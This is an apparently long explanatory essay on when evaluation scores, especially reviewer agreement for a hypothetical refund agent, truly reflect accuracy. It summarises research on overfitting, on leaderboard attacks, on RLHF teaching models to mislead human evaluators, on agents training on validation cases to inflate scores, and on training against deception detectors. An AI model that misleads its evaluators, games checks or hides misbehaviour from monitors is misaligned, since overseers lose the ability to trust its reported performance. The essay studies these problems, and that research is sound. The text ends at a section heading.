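Two studies from 2019 compared heavily reused tests with fresh ones and found less damage than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 11–14% on the new images, mostly because they differed from the old ones. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. If their improvements had come from fitting the old test, they should have disappeared on the new one.

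Competitions provide a cleaner comparison, because the organisers draw the public and final test sets together. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues studied more than one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against the public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

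Similarity between models may be part of the explanation. Suppose the refund shop's engineers test twenty versions on 1,000 cases, and reviewers would agree with each version on 97.5% of future cases. Any one version has about an 18% chance of scoring 98% or more by luck. If the versions made their mistakes independently, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of the twenty scored that high. But if they gave nearly identical answers, their scores would be nearly the same, and the chance would stay close to 18%. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that models in ordinary research are often this similar, and proved stronger guarantees for models that agree with one another.

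More recently, Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models, using eight designs on each of five image and language benchmarks. In each of 30 runs of each design on each benchmark, they tried 30 random settings, then picked the best once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with only 2,767 examples. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

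Unlike ordinary variation, however, which can move a score either way, choosing on the test set can only raise it. The rankings were more robust. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two pairs of neighbouring models changed places and the winner never changed. But when only one model at a time was tuned on it, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. The refund shop would make the same unfair comparison if it tuned a new version on the holdout and compared it with an old version that had not been tuned there. Fregonara and colleagues searched at random, without using earlier results to decide what to try next, and they expect that more adaptive methods could overfit more.

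Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a more adaptive method. They gave AI research agents eight machine-learning tasks, from classifying census records to training a small language model. The agents ran up to several hundred experiments per task and saw the model's score on a validation set after each one. Scores on a separate holdout rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting. In further runs, the agents saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and the results were as good or slightly better.

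Bertran and colleagues think that successful strategies generalise because they are simple. To test this, they had an agent summarise each winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. They then gave a fresh agent the summary and the training data, but not the validation set, and it matched the original result within a 5% margin in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can name a type of model and a few settings, but it has little room for the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples.

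Software that improves itself can adopt many false improvements without much harm overall. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classified forest land. Over 200 rounds, the software tested every change on the same 2,000 cases and kept the best one if it raised the score. Under this simple rule, it adopted about 390 changes across 30 runs, including 75 false improvements that brought no gain on unseen cases. Under the worst rule they tried, 20.7% of adopted changes were false improvements. Yet with the simple rule, the final program really was 7.0 points better than the first, and the reused cases overstated the gain by only 0.4 points. With 10,000 cases, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, although the number of false improvements hardly changed.

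People may also misjudge which results come from overfitting. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents improved programs for analysing Quran recitations against a visible score, so a higher score could reflect either a better algorithm or more overfitting. The researchers expected one agent's solution to fail on new data, but its central algorithm transferred best in a second study.

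The most serious qualification is that the Ladder's protection weakens when a leaderboard ranks models by many criteria, as leaderboards for language models often do by covering many tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that with a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed for k submissions grows with log k, as it would if developers had fixed their models in advance. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, and users can weight the criteria as they like, the required size grows with √k, so a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as many test cases.

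They demonstrated the weakness by attacking stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attack resembles the experiment with random data. They started with two models of different strengths and generated thousands of random rules for deciding which model answers which question. They submitted each rule to the leaderboard, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback. The first showed a rule's overall score only if it beat all previous scores. The second showed a rule's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one.

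With task-by-task feedback, the combined rule took first place on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the benchmark. With overall scores alone, the range was 1% to 76%. On HELM Lite, the rates were 99.2% with task-by-task feedback and 0.8% with overall scores alone. The combined rule never came first on the held-out questions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes anything similar, since developers don't improve models by submitting 32,768 random rules. But the experiment shows that years of good experience with single scores may not carry over to detailed ones.

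Apart from the deliberate attack, the inflation in these experiments was under three points, and usually under one on larger test sets. This suggests that ordinary tuning on the refund shop's holdout is unlikely to raise an agent's score from 93.3% to 98%. It could easily raise a score from 97.5% to 98%, though, especially if the holdout has only 1,000 cases.

### From the theory to a review log

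Each element of the theory has a counterpart at the shop.

| In the theory | At the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Analyst | The engineers, and any software that proposes changes to the agent |
| Holdout | The 1,000 reviewed cases kept out of training |
| Query | A run of one version of the agent on those cases |
| Answer | The agreement rate, or anything else the engineers see |

The match is close if the engineers see one agreement rate per version. It is looser if a dashboard breaks the rate down by product, refund size and reviewer, because each breakdown gives the engineers another way to call a version the best, as in Allouah and Duchi's task-by-task feedback. Holdout results can also carry over in the analyst's memory. If the engineers use a coding agent to improve the refund agent, its notes from an earlier run may include those results. For this reason, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*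 recommends checking an agent's persistent memory and account settings after every run.

The match no longer holds once the engineers see the cases themselves. An agreement rate on 1,000 cases has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information. A list of the 67 cases that ended in disagreement has about 10¹⁰⁵ possible values, or 350 bits, even without the corrections. Before the engineers have seen any results, the union bound guarantees the next version's agreement rate to within 4.3 points at 95% confidence. The margin grows to 7.3 points after they have seen one rate, and to 35 points, too wide to be useful, after they have seen one list of disagreements. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound no longer rules out a large one.

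Bertran and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave their research agents the validation cases as well as the scores. They also told the agents to maximise validation performance whatever it took and, for several tasks, used small validation sets or wrong labels so that memorising would improve the validation result. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained on validation cases or mixed them into the training data. Because the instructions changed along with the access, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the agents could hardly have trained on the validation cases if they had seen only the scores.

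Fine-tuning on disagreements deliberately gives the agent whole labelled cases, so a later test on those cases would measure leakage, which Thresholdout's noise could not prevent. An engineer can cause a milder version of the same problem by reading the 67 disagreements in the holdout and writing an instruction to fix each one. No holdout case enters the training data, but the agent gets many of the answers through those instructions.

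The shop also receives 10,000 new requests every month, whereas the analyst in the theory has to keep reusing one fixed holdout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a simple union bound is valid again if developers freeze each candidate before they collect a fresh sample to test it. Testing twenty versions to two-point accuracy would require a separate sample of about 8,400 cases for each, so the shop could test one version a month. This is slow, but the engineers could study every old case in as much detail as they liked.

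New cases remove the dependence on old answers only if the version, including its decision memory, is frozen. The bound also assumes independent cases, and forty complaints about the same faulty headphones are closer to one case than to forty. Sun and colleagues point out that selection and repeated testing cause errors even with fresh data, so a manager who looks at a new rate every month and promotes the agent the first time it reaches 98% may be acting on a lucky result.

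The theory also assumes that each case has a correct answer before the test begins. In live review, the agent's proposal can influence the reviewer's answer, and using fresh cases doesn't prevent this.

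## Fitting the reviewer: why fresh cases are not enough

Suppose the refund shop avoids both leakage and adaptive reuse. Its engineers fine-tune the agent on January's corrections, freeze the new version and its decision memory, and then calculate the agreement rate on 10,000 February requests that neither they nor the agent have seen. The manager can fairly object that this test reuses nothing, and that because each month brings new customers with new orders, the agreement rate should be as trustworthy as the score on an exam with new questions.

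The objection is right that fresh cases make February's rate a sound estimate of how often these reviewers will accept the agent's proposals in March. But the same reviewers wrote the January corrections, and training on those corrections made the agent better at producing what they accept. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of error, January's records contain few corrections of it, so the agent keeps making it and they overlook it again in February.

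### Easy errors and hard errors

Reviewers miss some kinds of errors more often than others. A mistaken full refund for a jacket returned after 34 days is easy to catch if the screen shows the delivery date next to the amount. Store credit for another jacket returned just as late looks correct, and a reviewer will catch the error only by opening the customer's photographs and seeing that the jacket arrived torn.

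Suppose the original agent makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, of which 600 are easy to see and 400 are hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and they wrongly reject 1% of the correct proposals. That makes 540 + 40 + 90 = 670 disagreements and an agreement rate of 93.3%, as before. The agent's true accuracy is 90%. (The earlier figure of 966 errors assumed that reviewers catch 60% of all errors. Here they catch 580 of 1,000, or 58%.)

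January's records therefore contain 540 corrections of easy errors but only 40 of hard ones. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers correct them, 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones disappear. The table's middle column shows the result on fresh cases. The last column shows a worse outcome, in which 150 of the removed errors return in a form that reviewers rarely notice.

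| Per 10,000 fresh cases | Before training | After training | After training, 150 errors return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Hard errors | 400 | 360 | 510 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 580 | 90 | 105 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 90 | 96 | 94 |
| Disagreements | 670 | 186 | 199 |
| Agreement rate | 93.3% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 58% | 21% | 18% |
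| Errors per disagreement | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

After training, the agent passes the 98% threshold on cases it has never seen. Reviewer sensitivity has fallen from 58% to 21% because training removed the errors that the reviewers were good at catching. Every reviewer still works exactly as carefully as before. Complacency and the rarity of errors can also lower sensitivity, but this calculation does not include them.

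More generally, let eᵢ be the number of errors of type i and sᵢ the share of them that reviewers catch. Training leaves eᵢ × (1 − sᵢ) errors of each type, and reviewer sensitivity becomes

S′ = Σ eᵢ(1 − sᵢ)sᵢ / Σ eᵢ(1 − sᵢ).

This is lower than the original Σ eᵢsᵢ / Σ eᵢ unless reviewers catch every type equally often, because the types they rarely catch now make up a larger share of the errors. If the shop's reviewers caught 58% of easy and hard errors alike, training would still cut the errors to 420, but reviewers would catch 244 of them and the agreement rate would be 96.6%. The agent would be just as accurate but would miss the threshold. Agreement is a point and a half higher in the shop's original case only because of which errors are left.

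A shop that had measured its reviewers before training would greatly underestimate the agent's errors afterwards. Suppose a specialist checks February's 186 disagreements and confirms that 90 of them were real errors. Dividing 90 by the old sensitivity of 58% gives about 155 errors in all, but the agent actually makes 420. Luo and Gao's formula, with the old net detection rate of 0.57, gives 151.

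The corrections also become worse training material. In January, reviewers changed a correct proposal in 90 of the 670 disagreements (13%). In February, they did so in 96 of 186 (52%). If the engineers also fine-tune on February's corrections, more than half of those examples will replace a correct proposal with something worse or merely different.

### A better agent with weaker evidence

The agent now makes 58% fewer errors, and the gap between its agreement rate and its true accuracy has narrowed from 3.3 percentage points to 2.3. That gap is the number of errors reviewers miss minus the number of correct proposals they reject, divided by the number of cases. It was (420 − 90) / 10,000 in January and is (330 − 96) / 10,000 in February. A manager who treats the agreement rate as the accuracy therefore overestimates accuracy by less than before.

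But disagreements fell by 72% and errors by only 58%, so there are now 2.3 errors for every disagreement, up from 1.5. A manager who takes the threshold to mean at most 200 errors a month will get more than 400.

Promotion might still be defensible. Before training, 420 errors a month got past the reviewers. If the shop drops review after training, 420 a month still reach customers, because under the assumption above, training removes exactly the share of each type of error that reviewers used to catch. Customers are no worse off, and the shop no longer pays for 10,000 reviews. Keeping the reviewers would reduce the number to 330, and the manager could reasonably decide that catching 90 more errors isn't worth the cost. But to decide that, the manager needs to know that the agent makes 420 errors, and can't learn this from the review records.

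The assumption about training is only a rough guide. It is consistent with Misra and colleagues' finding that edits from simulated users who attended to only some of their preferences hardly reduced what a thorough user still had to change. But an agent could do better than assumed if 40 corrections of hard errors were enough for it to learn the rule behind them, and it could also do worse.

### When an easy error becomes a hard one

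Suppose the agent learns from January's corrections that late returns should get store credit, and starts to propose credit for every late return, including jackets that arrived torn. It no longer makes the error that reviewers noticed, which was giving refunds after the 30-day limit. But it now wrongly proposes credit for the torn jackets, and reviewers notice this only if they open the photographs.

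If 150 of the 540 removed errors come back this way, the agent makes 570 errors. Reviewers catch 105 of them, and the agreement rate is 98.0%, just enough for promotion. True accuracy is 94.3%, so the gap between agreement and accuracy is 3.7 points, wider than before training. The agent is still much better than the original. But if the shop now drops review, 570 errors a month reach customers, up from 420 when reviewers checked the original agent's work.

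The risk depends partly on how the engineers train the agent. A correction contains the reviewer's own answer, which is usually right, but an approval contains only the agent's proposal, and in January reviewers approved 420 wrong proposals. A system that trains on approvals, as the Digital Apprentice does, would treat those 420 as examples of good work. Reinforcement learning that rewards acceptance could do more damage, because it reinforces any change that gets more proposals accepted, whether the change removes errors or makes them harder for reviewers to notice.

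### Experiments on training for approval

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes language models more correct or only more convincing. In RLHF, engineers usually train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people will approve, then train the language model to score well on it.

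The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how their evaluators checked code.

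The researchers then recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

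| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong answers themselves had become harder to recognise, as in the last column of the refund example. The loss of easy errors, which lowers sensitivity in the middle column, can't be the main explanation here because both versions of the model were wrong on the same questions. The evaluators hadn't become lazy either, since they took the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

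In the reading task, the people who judged the results also differed from those whose judgements had shaped the training. New reviewers may therefore not be enough to protect a test if they share the old ones' weaknesses. As a control, the researchers trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong.

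Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The program also cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of examples, the model being trained could not have determined the answer either. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

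Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences, using a newer model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Without the passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two settings. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often can't check a long source either.

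The refund shop can learn more from this dispute than from either result alone. A reward model without access to the passage is much like a reviewer who sees the agent's summary of a request but not the order history or the photographs. Training on that reviewer's judgements may teach the agent little except what looks right. The same kind of training produced a large, real improvement when the source of the reward had access to the facts.

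*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a remedy for cases where evaluators differ in strictness. The researchers label the training data by how strict each evaluator was, then give the model a strict label when they use it. This reduced the rate at which the model wrongly agreed from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. The method worked in only six of nine runs, and the other three models stayed as prone to agreeing as before. To try this, a shop would first have to find out which of its reviewers are strict, and it can't learn that from the agreement rate.

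### Corrections and replies from a working support desk

Two studies from the company T-Tech show how these problems appear in live customer support. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses operators' feedback both to train the software and to decide when it may act alone, much as the refund shop plans to do.

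A language model proposes the next step in a support case, and an operator accepts or corrects it. The developers later train the model on the corrections. They use the accept and reject decisions to train a second model, the critic, which estimates whether a proposed step is right. The system carries out a step without asking the operator only if the critic's score reaches a threshold. The developers set that threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the steps it lets through, for example 90%.

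Training on corrections helped. Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 corrected steps to 170,000 steps from ordinary logs and tested the model on about 2,500 rejected steps. It chose the operator's correction on 25.7% of them, up from 14.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary steps stayed at about 71%.

But the model also learned operators' preferences. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejected steps and estimated that 37.2% of the rejections came from such preferences or concerned optional steps. If the same were true at the refund shop, about 250 of the 670 disagreements would not involve an error. An agent that learned these preferences would raise its agreement rate by several points and save reviewers some work, without getting more refunds right.

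Besides measuring the acceptance rate, the researchers ran a randomised comparison with about 15,500 customers per group. The system reduced operators' active time per customer by 39% and handled 45% of sessions without an operator. Operators who didn't know how each case had been handled scored the quality of the outcomes, and the scores showed no significant difference from cases handled entirely by people. The comparison could have missed a small decline in quality, and these evaluators may overlook the same things as their colleagues. Still, this is better evidence than the acceptance rate, because their scores were not used to set the critic's threshold.

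A reviewer's answer can be correct and still be a bad training target for an agent. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked past operator replies about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. They split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each claim in the documents and customer records available to the agent. They could fully verify 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims.

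Few of the unverified claims seem to have been false. Operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples that the researchers inspected by hand. But operators could often see records that the agent could not, and an agent trained to copy them learns to state facts it can't know. At the refund shop, a reviewer might check a system the agent can't open, then write that the warehouse has received the jacket. The agent could learn to write the same sentence on every return, and reviewers would accept it whenever it was true or they didn't check.

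Stoianov and colleagues measured how much harm such copying does. They trained a model with a reward for including as many of the operator's claims as possible. An automated judge flagged 82.4% of its written answers for unsupported statements, distortions or broken rules, compared with 68.6% for the untrained model. Yet the share of responses that addressed the customer's need rose slightly, to 89.4%. Limiting the reward to verified claims lowered the flagged share only to 76.7%, because the reward still did not penalize unsupported ones. The final reward, which put most weight on whether the agent's own evidence supported its statements, lowered the flagged share to 8.6%.

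Imitating operators more closely did not make the agent more useful either. One version learned to match the structure and tone of ideal operator answers, and an automated judge preferred its answers to the final version's in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% of the final version's.

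The researchers also tested the final agent on 500 conversations from two weeks later, excluding customers who appeared in the training data or the original test. The judge flagged 7.1% of its answers, close to the 8.6% in the original test. This makes leakage and adaptive reuse unlikely explanations for the good score. But the agent may still have learned to produce answers the judge wouldn't flag, since the same language model, GPT-5.5, also helped calculate the training reward.

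Changing the judge addresses that possibility. Three other language models scored the final agent and a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. All three preferred the final agent, but the share of its answers that they flagged ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%. That variation matters for anyone using a fixed threshold. The most direct evidence came from professional quality assessors, who found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 live segments, well below the company's limit of 5%.

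People made systematic mistakes in this project too. While checking the automated judge against human reviewers, the researchers found that the reviewers' screen had corrupted some currency symbols. Reviewers flagged 139 of 1,025 answers because of these symbols, although the original answers were fine. A refund agent fine-tuned on such corrections would learn to change correct prices, and its agreement rate with reviewers would go up.

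### Evidence that learning from corrections works

A theorem supports training on corrections. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn a task by imitating an expert. If a program is trained only on the expert's own work, its first mistake can lead to a situation the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow and makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps.

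Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a program to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The program performs the task itself and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert states the right action for every situation the program reached.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the program, and repeat from step 2.
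5. At the end, they keep the version that does best on validation data.

Let J(π) be the total cost of the mistakes that a program π makes over the task, and J(π*) the expert's. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one version π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + u × T × ε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single program of the chosen kind could achieve over all situations collected, and u limits how much one departure from the expert can add to later mistakes. If u is 1, the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². For a 20-step refund with a 1% error rate, Tε is 0.2 mistakes and T²ε is 4.

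This guarantee applies to new cases. It covers the situations that the trained program itself gets into, which are the ones that matter after promotion. Correcting an agent's own proposals has the same advantage, which is why Borovkov and colleagues call their training loop "DAgger-like".

However, the guarantee only limits how much worse the program can be than the expert. If the expert never opens the photographs, J(π*) includes the cost of every torn jacket, and a program can satisfy the bound while making all the expert's errors. DAgger also requires an action from the expert in every situation, whereas a reviewer at the refund shop mostly clicks "accept". If the software records each accepted proposal as the reviewer's own answer, the 420 errors that reviewers missed enter the data as expert advice. Reviewers might have caught some of them if they had to write an answer before seeing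 the proposal.

The theorem also assumes that the program keeps receiving answers for whatever situations it reaches. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested whether human judgements about one kind of situation carry over to others. They wrote ten scenarios in which a rule seems to forbid something reasonable, with six versions of each that vary how far the action would break the rule. In one version, a shop accepts returned items only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people who saw this version, 72.7% would process the return, but language models usually refused.

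The researchers fine-tuned models on people's decisions and explanations for a single scenario, then tested them on other scenarios. They measured the gap between how often a model refused and how often people did, averaged over the scenarios and versions.

| Average gap from people's refusal rates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Tested on the scenario used for training | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
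| Tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

The GPT-4o models had been trained on only 50 explanations each. In a separate analysis, DiSorbo and colleagues rejected the idea that the models had simply learned to refuse less often in every case. Explanations mattered for GPT-4o, which was still 29.3 points from people after training on 303 yes-or-no answers. Gemini came slightly closer to people with yes-or-no answers, at 16.2 points, than with explanations, so recording reasons doesn't help every model.

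These results are evidence against dismissing the refund agent's improvement entirely. An agent that learns from corrections to its refund decisions on late jackets may well handle furniture better too. But the results measure agreement with ordinary people who had no special knowledge of the company's rules, and they don't show whether those people were right. A model that can carry people's good judgement over to new situations can probably carry over their blind spots too.

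The 50 explanations also suggest that the assumption about hard errors may be too pessimistic. Suppose the shop's 40 corrections of hard errors come with clear reasons, and training removes half of the hard errors instead of a tenth. The agent then makes 60 easy errors and 200 hard ones, so its true accuracy is 97.4%. Reviewers disagree with 171 proposals, so the agreement rate is 98.3%.

That agent is much better, but the shop could hardly tell from the agreement rate. With the same reviewers, agents with true accuracies of 97.4%, 95.8% and 94.3% have agreement rates of 98.3%, 98.1% and 98.0%. In a month of 10,000 cases, each rate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

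### When a rise in agreement is real

A rise in agreement on fresh cases means that reviewers now find less to change. If they still catch the same share of the agent's errors and reject correct proposals as rarely as before, it also means that the agent makes proportionally fewer errors. Training on those reviewers' corrections tends to change the share of errors they catch, though not always.

The condition is most likely to hold when the reviewer can see everything that decides the case and has time to look. If the shop puts the photographs and the delivery date on the same screen as the proposal, errors about torn jackets are no longer hard errors. Reviewers then correct most of them, training removes most of them, and those that remain still show up as disagreements. If reviewers caught every error and rejected nothing correct, agreement would equal accuracy both before and after training.

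The answers in the training records also have to be right. Engineers can leave out corrections that only express a preference, and avoid treating every approval as proof that a proposal was correct. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for bad labels. The method estimates how each training label affects a model's error on a small set of examples with trusted labels, and flags the labels that seem to increase it. People who checked 100 flagged labels in a widely used dataset judged 47 of them wrong. The share in the whole dataset is presumably much lower, because the method selected these as suspicious. At the refund shop, the trusted examples would have to include torn jackets, or the method would not look for that mistake.

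Planting known errors may not reveal a fall in the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch. If the shop plants obvious errors, such as a refund after 34 days, reviewers catch 90% of them both before and after training. If it plants easy and hard errors in January's proportions, they catch 58% both times. Neither test detects the fall to 21%, because reviewers still catch each type of error at the same rate and only the mix has changed. The shop can't reproduce the new mix without knowing which errors the agent still makes.

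To find out whether the agent has become more accurate, someone has to check a random sample of its proposals, including accepted ones, with access to the facts that reviewers tend to miss. In 1,000 fresh cases, a specialist who opens the photographs would expect to find about 26 errors if the agent is 97.4% accurate and 57 if it is 94.3% accurate. The margins of error are 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points, so the specialist can tell these two agents apart, which the manager cannot do with ten times as many cases. If the specialist finds that errors have fallen about as much as disagreements, the rise in agreement reflects a real improvement in accuracy.

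## Safety checks used in training and safety checks held back

A specialist who opens the customers' photographs finds errors that the refund shop's reviewers miss. These findings are the manager's best evidence about the agent. They are also the engineers' best available training material, because the review records contain few corrections of such errors. If the engineers train on them, the agent may improve, but the specialist's next check may be weaker evidence about the agent.

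AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, debate the same choice. A developer with a test that usually detects deceptive models could train models to pass it, or hold it back and use it only on finished models.

### MacDermott's argument

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses of a test have very different results. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his argument. In the example, developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, but only 10% of them produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because any misaligned model that fails is only a small change in weights away from a misaligned model that passes.

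Suppose the developers hold the test back. They pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If it fails, they discard it and try another idea, until a model passes. Of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

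odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (10 / 90) × (90 / 10) = 1.

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. Since 180 of the 1,000 models pass, the developers need about 5.6 attempts on average to get one that passes.

Suppose they instead train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. A misaligned model can avoid the penalty through a small change that leaves it misaligned. If all models end up passing, P(pass | aligned) and P(pass | misaligned) are both 1, so the probability that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

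MacDermott compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French, but if you put up a poster offering a fortune for the translation, the first to succeed may have looked it up.

The 50% figure follows mathematically from the assumptions, while the 10% figure is a judgement about training. MacDermott calls the 10% only the probable answer, because nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the course of training.

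MacDermott also accepts that the real numbers may be worse. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass a held-back test, a pass changes the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Several such tests could do better if their mistakes were independent. Passing seven would multiply the original odds by 128, giving a model a 56% chance of being aligned.

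### Do the assumptions hold?

The 50% figure depends on each idea having an independent 10% chance of working. One commenter objected that ideas may well succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard. MacDermott agreed that holding back the test matters only if some ideas work and others don't. A longer reply, also from 2025, called independence very unrealistic because the ideas come from one community whose members talk to each other.

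Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if two fail before the third passes, it is about 1%. Developers who retry until a model passes will end up with one that has, on average, a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if they had never tested. The 2025 reply therefore recommends using failures to learn which ideas to abandon.

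The same reply questions whether any test is ever fully held back. Ordinary training contains many signals that correlate with alignment, and the internet text that models learn from may include demonstrations of the test itself. The refund shop has a mild version of this problem because its reviewers correct a few of the torn-jacket errors, and training on those corrections pushes the agent slightly towards what the specialist looks for.

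Training on a check may also produce more aligned models, which MacDermott's example rules out. The reply applies Bayes' rule separately to each way of training. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but leaves them only three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, instead of nine times. The odds that a model that passes is aligned are then (30 / 70) × 3, or 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. That is slightly better than the 50% from holding the test back. If training made the test worthless, it would have to raise the share of aligned models above 50% to be the better choice.

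The reply concludes that developers should train on a safety check in some cases and hold it back in others. Some checks may work better early in training, while the model is still too weak to fake the right answer, and others may be more useful if held back. A held-back test is less useful to a developer who can afford only one training run, because that developer can't discard a model that fails.

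The 2026 essay tentatively favours more training on such checks. It argues that developers already train on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as ratings of a model's answers, and that today's models behave fairly well as a result. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to accept training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internal workings. The essay also accepts that such training partly rewards better-hidden misbehaviour, and that a check used in training provides little evidence about the finished model. It therefore suggests training on some checks and holding back others, preferably ones that fail in different circumstances. But it considers it plausible that developers could safely train on all their checks if these were diverse enough.

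Commenters on the essay objected to that last suggestion, arguing that without a held-back check, nobody could tell whether training had produced good behaviour or just hidden bad behaviour. The author replied that developers can also reason about which outcome a training method makes likely, and that they might reasonably accept a held-back check somewhat similar to the training checks in exchange for better training. The commenters' argument is stronger when someone must justify relying on the model, because even if reasoning about the training method makes success plausible, it can't reveal that this particular model turned out badly.

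### Experiments on training with detectors

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training on a detector sometimes improves behaviour, which would never happen if MacDermott's 10% were right in general.

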